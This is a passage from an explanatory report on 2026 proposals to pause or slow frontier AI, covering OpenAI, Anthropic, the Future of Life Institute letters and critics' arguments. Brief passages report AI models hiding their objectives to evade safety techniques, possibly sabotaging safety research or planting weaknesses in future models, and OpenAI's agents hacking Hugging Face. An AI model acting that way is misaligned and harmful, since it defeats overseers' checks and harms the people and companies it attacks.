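Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The essay called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common "safety bars", standards a developer must meet before going further. It said governments should make these standards compulsory and have auditors, national agencies or international bodies enforce them. This went well beyond the June blueprint, which gave nobody outside the company the power to stop anything.

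### The comparison with the atomic agency

OpenAI has wanted an international body since at least May 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). The body would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The three also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year. They thought stopping development altogether would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

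Altman repeated the comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, and said the body would have to respond quickly to events. In May, Lehane suggested that the United States lead the body and that China be a member. He said it could be formed by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

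In a *Financial Times* article of 1 July, after G7 leaders discussed the idea at a lunch, Altman proposed a milder body, a "US-led international forum". It would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman still cited the atomic agency as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. But the 2023 body would have had inspectors and the power to restrict deployment, while the forum would rely mainly on access to AI to get countries and companies to comply.

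The atomic agency has less power than its reputation suggests, and it cannot force a country to let inspectors in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept the agency's checks, as VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains. Each country declares its nuclear material and activities, and inspectors verify that the declaration is correct and complete. They report any breach to the director general, who reports it to a board of 35 countries. The board can cut off the agency's technical help, and it must refer the case to the United Nations, including the Security Council.

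In Iran, for example, inspectors had no access to key nuclear sites after Israel and the United States attacked the country, according to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and that Iran rejected the decision's legal basis.

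Parts of the comparison are sound. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency during the Cold War, so rivals can share an inspectorate. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute and electricity, which an inspector might track somewhat the way the agency tracks uranium. Altman's offer of AI to countries that follow the rules resembles the agency's offer of help with civilian nuclear power.

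But the treaty is a poor model for a pause. Its compulsory inspections are meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and American and Soviet arsenals grew for decades while the agency carried them out. A slowdown in frontier AI would have to bind the leaders, the United States and China, and each can veto action by the Security Council. If an AI agency with the same powers caught either of them cheating, it could report the breach but probably do nothing more. A data centre would also be harder to inspect than an enrichment plant, because inspectors cannot tell from the building what its chips are computing.

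### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

OpenAI stated its own commitments most clearly on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, and wanted international standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane also said that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe.

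| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments set the rules, but under the June blueprint companies keep the final say on releases. | The June essay names no referee for a joint pause. Amodei's proposals let a government block releases and, in their latest form, training. |
| What triggers a slowdown | "When needed", in June. In September, shared safety bars that nobody has written yet. | The June essay does not specify. Under the law Amodei proposes, models reach set levels of ability without matching safety measures. |
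| Promise to stop | It will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. | It expects to join a pause if rivals verifiably do, and says it would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. |
| State laws | Federal law overrides them on frontier safety. | Federal law sets a minimum, which states can exceed in most areas. |

The first row is odd because OpenAI insisted more strongly in June that governments must decide, yet it was Amodei who proposed giving a government a veto. Pachocki and Lehane narrowed that difference in September by backing a compulsory safety standard, which would have little effect unless somebody could stop a company that failed to meet it.

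OpenAI's promise on stopping is firmer than Anthropic's June promise because it does not depend on what rivals do. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The company had paused some training that summer. But Lehane tied the promise to OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its own rules in February.

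The two companies also disagreed about whether they needed permission to begin slowing down. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for it or for a waiver. Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. The June blueprint had not required any such document before training.

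A day later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the body as self-regulatory and modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers. Lehane had written that industry standards would complement government rules, not replace them. But if Congress passes nothing, the companies will write the shared rules themselves, which OpenAI argued against in June.

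## The case for stopping without waiting for rivals, from the 2023 letter to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both name conditions under which they would stop, and both keep building in the meantime. Some of their critics think a company that believes its work could end in loss of control should stop without waiting for its rivals to agree.

### The 2023 letter

Campaigners had spent three years asking for a pause before Anthropic published its essay. The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. The Institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a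 moratorium.

The request was fairly narrow, since labs could have kept working with models up to the level of GPT-4. The Institute wrote that it did not want to pause AI development in general. Companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

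In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute named Yoshua Bengio (one of the most prominent AI scientists), the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the early signers. Elon Musk also signed, and Daily Maverick named him in its headline, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). The Institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

Nobody paused, and the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that today's systems are much more powerful than GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months.

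On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, according to IT Brew (2023). The statement contained no specific demands, but critics have been able to point out ever since that the heads of three leading labs signed a warning about extinction and kept building AI.

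The letter and Anthropic's June essay compare as follows:

| | 2023 letter | Anthropic's June 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A nonprofit that trains no frontier models | A frontier developer |
| Trigger | None needed: stop immediately | Not specified, but others must verifiably stop too |
| Length | At least six months | "Temporarily", with no figure |
| Scope | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Frontier AI development, which developers could slow or pause |
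| Verification | The pause should be verifiable, by means the letter leaves open | Has to exist before the pause, and Anthropic will research it |
| Role of governments | Impose a moratorium if companies do not act quickly | Policymakers join the discussions, with no set role in the pause |
| What the proposer promises | Nothing comparable, since it has no such training to stop | Research and meetings, and an expectation that it would join |

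The Institute, like Anthropic, wanted a verifiable pause that all the key developers joined. It did not ask one company to stop alone, so the letter supports a unilateral pause less strongly than people sometimes assume. The two proposals differ mainly in timing, who made them and what happens if someone refuses.

In 2023 the Institute wanted companies to stop before anyone had worked out how to check on them, while Anthropic wants the checks first. Anthropic also has a great deal of revenue to lose, and the Institute had none. That makes Anthropic's offer more meaningful if it is sincere, but it also gives people more reason to doubt that it is. Most important here, one leading developer's refusal to stop could release Anthropic from its promise, whereas the 2023 letter left governments to deal with any company that refused.

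Amodei has said that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He may be right, but the Institute had other uses for the time. Some of what it asked for, such as common safety standards and outside checks on developers, is close to what Amodei proposed in 2026. Favaro and Clark worry that the world doesn't have decades to build a verification system, and governments that had started tracking computing power in 2023 would be three years further along.

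### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The institute counts 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

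The 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause, while the 2025 statement instead sets conditions for lifting its ban. Favaro and Clark said a credible pause must specify such conditions, among other things, but did not propose any. The statement's conditions are loose because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and "strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. The statement also targets a technology that does not exist yet, so a company could sign it and keep training its next model, arguing that the model won't be superintelligent.

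A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would deal with that loophole. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Much of the draft covers how members would check on each other, because the plan is for a joint stop rather than for one company or country to stop alone.

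Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of MIRI's draft. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

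This reverses Anthropic's order. Favaro and Clark would first develop a way to verify a pause, then reach an agreement, then stop, while Lifland would stop first in order to get an agreement. His plan also lets the country that stops first resume, so it would not have to wait indefinitely while its rivals caught up.

In June, the campaign group ControlAI complained that Anthropic was not calling for a pause at all. By the autumn, some people who had worked at Anthropic were complaining too.

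### Two departures from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026).

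Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing on.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Forlini complained that he never answered the obvious question of what people should do about it. Coxon did give a vague answer, urging researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions".

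His claim about his colleagues' beliefs has better support, because two of them confirmed it publicly while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that the staff believe AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking personally, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

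Shaya Zarkesh, a second former employee, was at Anthropic for longer, joining in October 2024 and coming to lead a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left in about August 2026, partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) is sure that Amodei cares immensely about the world and does not think the company is insincere. Zarkesh thinks the trouble starts with that care, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and each compromise on safety then becomes easier to justify.

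Zarkesh traces this through Anthropic's history. At first its founders were unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later they wanted to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually pushing it forward seemed desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to get a decision that might make the company fall behind.

This is one person's impression, and people who quit a company tend to remember it differently from people who stay. But it describes how a safety-minded company could end up racing without anyone in it acting in bad faith. The steps are easy to check against Anthropic's public statements, including the promise it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

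### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement criticises Anthropic for trying to be the first to build AI that improves itself, when the company's own warnings are that people might lose control of such AI or that it might leave too much power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of exploiting its reputation for safety while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The last sentence begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

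The signers are an unusual mix. They include the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, who want governments to halt the most dangerous AI work, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. But they also include Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers are Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the novelist Joanne Harris. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

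They could all sign because the statement asks readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" and doesn't ask the company to stop. Someone who wants a pause can agree with that, and so can someone who wants everybody to have powerful AI and sees Anthropic as a would-be monopolist. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread well beyond the usual safety campaigners, but it doesn't show that a thousand people supported a pause, and Verdon presumably didn't.

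### Why critics think the condition asks too little

One argument against Anthropic's position is moral. Most people accept that nobody should do something that has a real chance of killing everyone, and that "someone else would do it anyway" is a poor excuse. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang would have found another driver. The excuse is even weaker for a participant who makes a difference, and Amodei concedes that Anthropic does. He wrote in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

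Soares is more cautious. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

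In principle, a company could meet Soares's standard without stopping. But the standard is demanding, and it is hard to see how Anthropic met it in June. Favaro and Clark offered research and meetings, while Amodei put the company's lobbying behind other proposals. Soares also complains about how Anthropic talks. In September the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon's concerns were mainly about Anthropic. Saying yes plainly and often would require far less of Anthropic than stopping, and it might do more to bring about a pause.

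The other argument is that Anthropic may never have to act on its promise, because it depends on other developers joining. Suppose five others have to join and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decided independently, all five would join only about a third of the time, and the problem of checking that they had stopped would still have to be solved. Each new company that reaches the frontier lowers the odds further.

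Real companies watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent. If one stopped, the next might be more willing to, and the odds could then be well above a third. But this requires one company to stop first, and Anthropic has not offered to.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) doubts supporters' reply that conditional promises are at least easier to get than a real pause. To keep a conditional promise, a company must decide that its rivals have done enough, based on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and how they will respond. Companies tend not to act on such evidence. Stopping its own training runs is a simpler decision because the company knows whether it has stopped.

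Irving wants a frontier lab to stop first and to resume if the others do not follow. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams and would move people to alignment work and products instead of firing them. It would invite other companies and countries to help tighten the definition over time.

This is a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attacked a cruder position. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes people who think a company must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" even if the race continues without it, and who have no plan for that case. Alexander also wants a global pause, but he wants a backup in which the most careful companies get ahead and then use their lead to work on alignment just before superintelligence arrives. Whether a company that stops early gives up that backup depends on how rivals react.

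The backup plan depends on a lead that may not exist. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that Anthropic is already following something like this plan, and expects it to have less than a month of lead left. If so, Anthropic's joint pause may never happen, and a pause by Anthropic alone would last only weeks.

### Anthropic's reply

Favaro and Clark agreed that one lab could pause alone immediately, but thought this would "change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

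Amodei replied at greater length on 30 November, starting with the moral argument. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk instead depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model, how closely they examine its inner workings and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero.

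If that is true, a careful company can lower the total risk by taking part. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He insists that the name does not refer to beating less careful developers to powerful AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In September he had also said that if careful people did not build AI, the world would either lose its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

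He admits that a company in the lead has more influence on the others but also speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tradeoff but has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

That last claim conflicts with Zarkesh's account of how hard it was to get such decisions made, and outsiders can't easily settle who is right. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, announced in the same essay, is a recent example in the company's favor, since it did not depend on what any rival did. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This shift is a small part of what Irving asked for. But Anthropic continued the rest of its research and presented the delay as a way to meet its own standards,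 not as an invitation for others to stop.

The weak point in the reply is the claim that careful developers can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz says that Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods. The race to the top spreads good practices between companies, but it can't spread a solution that nobody has, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence.

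Amodei and his critics also disagree about the burden of proof. The 2023 signers wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, and the 2025 signers wanted scientists to agree on that first. Amodei would continue unless Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Hubinger describes Anthropic as a company that does not know how to align superintelligence but hopes to find out. Such a company would have to stop under the signers' rules but could continue under Amodei's.

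## The charge that the call is marketing or a barrier to competitors

Most people who want Anthropic to stop accept that it believes its warnings. Other critics doubt that, or think the warnings help the company's business whether or not anyone there believes them. They make three accusations, often together: that the warning advertises how powerful Claude is, that rules built around a pause would protect today's leading companies from newer ones, and that the promise to pause requires no sacrifice because its condition will never be met.

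Evidence for one accusation can count against another. For example, a pause that never happens can't keep anyone out of the market. A sincere promise can also require little of the people making it.

### The money around the June essay

In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Quartz (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which made it worth more than OpenAI. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft filing for a share sale. The essay came out three days later. On 9 June the company released two new frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the commentary from Fudan University points out.

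OpenAI did much the same thing. Semafor reported OpenAI's filing for a share sale together with Altman's call for an international body that could slow frontier development. OpenAI said it hadn't decided when to sell, and by late October Parekh expected the sale in 2027.

The dates make suspicion reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Investors had agreed the May price before the essay appeared, and the company's value had already grown two and a half times in about three months. The Institute had also promised the data on 7 May, although Anthropic may well have been planning the share sale by then. Semafor noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer. Google has traded on the stock market for two decades, so it had no debut to promote.

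Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a price above the expected range and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. Investors had many reasons to buy that were unrelated to the essay. For example, Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, had reportedly grown from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August.

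### Whether the warning is an advertisement

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping a product as so good that it's bad. The claim that software makes engineers faster is common, so it attracts less news coverage than the claim that software might one day build its own successor and escape human control. People who don't believe in the danger may still conclude that the product is remarkable, and some of them are customers or investors.

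Fudan's researchers made this argument about the June essay specifically. Favaro and Clark used Anthropic's internal data to argue that the risks were getting closer, and the researchers said the same data showed investors how advanced the company's technology was. They also argued that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from competitors and adds to its value, so improving that reputation just before a share sale would make commercial sense.

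Many others had the same reaction. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay potentially scary "because it's also great marketing". The computer scientist Cal Newport called it "a classic of the form" in a *New York Times* article quoted by West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). According to Fudan, Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to talking up a danger to sell the protection.

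The essay qualifies two of its flattering numbers, which counts against the charge that it is mainly an advertisement, since copywriters rarely do that. Favaro and Clark opened by saying that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, but much further down they wrote that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a footnote, they also told readers not to rely on the absolute size of their most dramatic result, a 52-fold speed-up of some training code. But copywriters also know that most people read the top of the page and skip the footnotes, and the eightfold figure was the one that news reports repeated.

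If the call were marketing, Anthropic should also have dropped it once it risked driving customers away. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to slow down, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the pledges were worrying some of the startups that buy their models. Amodei repeated the message anyway in November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

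Anthropic's shares rose when he announced a delay to the next model's training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, put the rise at more than 15%. It also mentioned that the market was expecting Anthropic to announce a discovery in cryptography, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. But the rise does weaken a common defence of Anthropic, that nobody would use frightening warnings to sell shares because they would scare investors off.

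### What Anthropic told investors

The filing, which became public on 26 October, is a better test than the essay of whether Anthropic's fear is sincere. If the fear were only for show, Anthropic should have given prospective investors a calmer account, especially since American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a filing.

Anthropic told investors much the same thing in its S-1 filing. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a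 growing part of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in future models. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also listed its own stance on safety as a business risk, because it could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

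The risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 are weaker evidence of sincerity than they appear. Lawyers put a wide range of dangers into a filing because shareholders find it hard to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

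Nolan and Mowshowitz were comparing the filing with different things. It is extraordinary next to other companies' filings but mild next to what Anthropic's own people say. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and "could pose" is a mild way to describe those odds to shareholders. So the company softened its message when it was selling shares. That fits badly with the idea that it uses warnings of doom to attract investors, since a company that believed such warnings worked would have made them stronger.

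### Whether the rules would shut out competitors

The accusation about competitors is older than the June essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to serve one company and burden its competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks was replying to Clark and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. The post is about state laws, and people who quote it against the pause are applying it too broadly. According to Fudan's researchers, Sacks extended the charge after the June essay, arguing that Anthropic wanted the government to suppress cheaper open-source models.

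Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, explains how Sacks thinks the strategy works. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Anthropic frightens politicians and the public about AI.
2. The government responds with strict rules.
3. Anthropic can easily afford to comply, while startups and the makers of open-source models cannot.
4. The competitors drop out, and Anthropic faces less competition.

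Anthropic has mostly supported exempting small developers from rules, which a company with this plan should resist. In August, Amodei replied on X that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers down and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. His November outline for legislation also covers only companies at or near the frontier.

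The third step is also weak, because the cost of complying with safety rules is not what keeps startups away from the frontier. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A startup that could raise that much could also afford safety tests. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains probably follow the rules more easily than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

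Sacks has a better case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once developers have released one, they can't take it back or see what people do with it. Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release. That would be awkward for Anthropic but impossible for open-weight developers, who might therefore have to stop releasing their most capable models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Nobody has written those rules yet, so it is unclear how much room they would leave.

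Sacks also warned that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Those are objections to the policy itself and don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

A pause would affect competitors differently from a testing law. Fudan's researchers report that Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position. They also report that analysts think a pause would immediately make it harder for new companies to enter the market. But under the June terms, only developers at or near the frontier would stop. A company a year behind could keep working and catch up, so the leaders would lose much of their lead.

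A pause would also benefit the leaders, because nobody could overtake them. They could keep selling their existing models without paying to train the next ones, and customers would choose between companies on price, reputation and service. That could suit a company with $65 billion in annual revenue very well. A pause would therefore help newcomers reach the frontier but stop them from passing it, and whether this protects Anthropic depends on how long the pause lasts.

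The best evidence for the charge is the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested in September, in the same essay as his call to slow down. Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) stresses this point. Competition law exists largely to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. AI companies may need an exemption to agree on a slowdown, but a cartel would ask for the same exemption. Amodei also promised in the essay that pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

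Critics on the safety side accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of claims that the company opposed independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The same critics say Clark falsely claimed that New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies, which is roughly the argument Sacks uses against Anthropic. Both sets of critics could be right if Anthropic supports rules that suit it and resists others. Most companies do that, and it is a milder charge than planning to frighten the government into removing its competitors.

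### Whether the promise costs anything

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He based this on Amodei's essays, which had convinced him that Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". He also thought there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. The magazine asked Anthropic how a pause would work and got no reply.

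If Giansiracusa is right that a slowdown is impossible, Anthropic can take credit for its offer without ever having to act on it. Fudan's researchers likewise thought Anthropic had expressed only a vague willingness to take part.

A company that believes stopping alone achieves little would make the same conditional promise as one that never intends to stop, so the wording can't show whether Anthropic is sincere. Better evidence is whether Anthropic keeps its promises, whether it works to bring about the condition it set, and whether it makes sacrifices that don't depend on what its rivals do.

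Anthropic's record on promises is poor. In February it dropped a training rule that applied regardless of what other companies did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Nolan recounts. Four months later the company made a promise that depended on its rivals. The reasoning is at least consistent, but both changes made it easier for Anthropic to carry on.

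According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In June, Favaro and Clark had said that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control over AI. The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic would lose by failing to close the loop only if its rivals closed it, and in a joint pause nobody would. But the plan gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep going until such a pause is certain. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

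Five weeks later, it delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone.

Anthropic can't easily blame its shareholders if it fails to do more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. Outside investors therefore couldn't outvote the founders on a decision to pause, and few companies of this size are as free to give up money for a principle.

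Anthropic has already given up some revenue. In February it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in court that this could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September.

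Fudan's researchers describe this dispute too as part of a "safety narrative" that strengthens the company's market position. That goes too far, because if losing billions of dollars counts as marketing, it is hard to imagine any conduct that wouldn't. Their stronger point is that Anthropic had reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. Neither episode has much to do with a pause, though. The dispute shows that Anthropic will give up a lot of money for some of its principles, but not whether slowing down is one of them.

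### Sincere belief and self-interest

Anthropic's defenders reply that its founders were afraid of AI long before they had anything to sell. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, remembers walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the days of its first language models, feeling that they had seen what was coming and "a little frightened". Clark was recalling this in 2025 and has an interest in the matter, so an outsider's account is more useful. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and found dread "a dominant theme" of the conversations there. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Roose said he felt like a restaurant critic faced with kitchen staff who would only talk about food poisoning. Anthropic was already selling Claude by then, but it was a far smaller business.

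The most convincing witnesses are people who left Anthropic. Zarkesh and Coxon had no reason to flatter the company and could have called the fear an act, but both described it as real.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was probably about right when he described the essay on X as a bit of navel-gazing, "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes his post as an example of people noticing a "strong flavor of marketing", which is odd, because Mollick saw more sincerity than marketing. People can believe something and also notice that it's good for business. If Zarkesh is right about Anthropic, this mixture is more worrying than plain cynicism would be.

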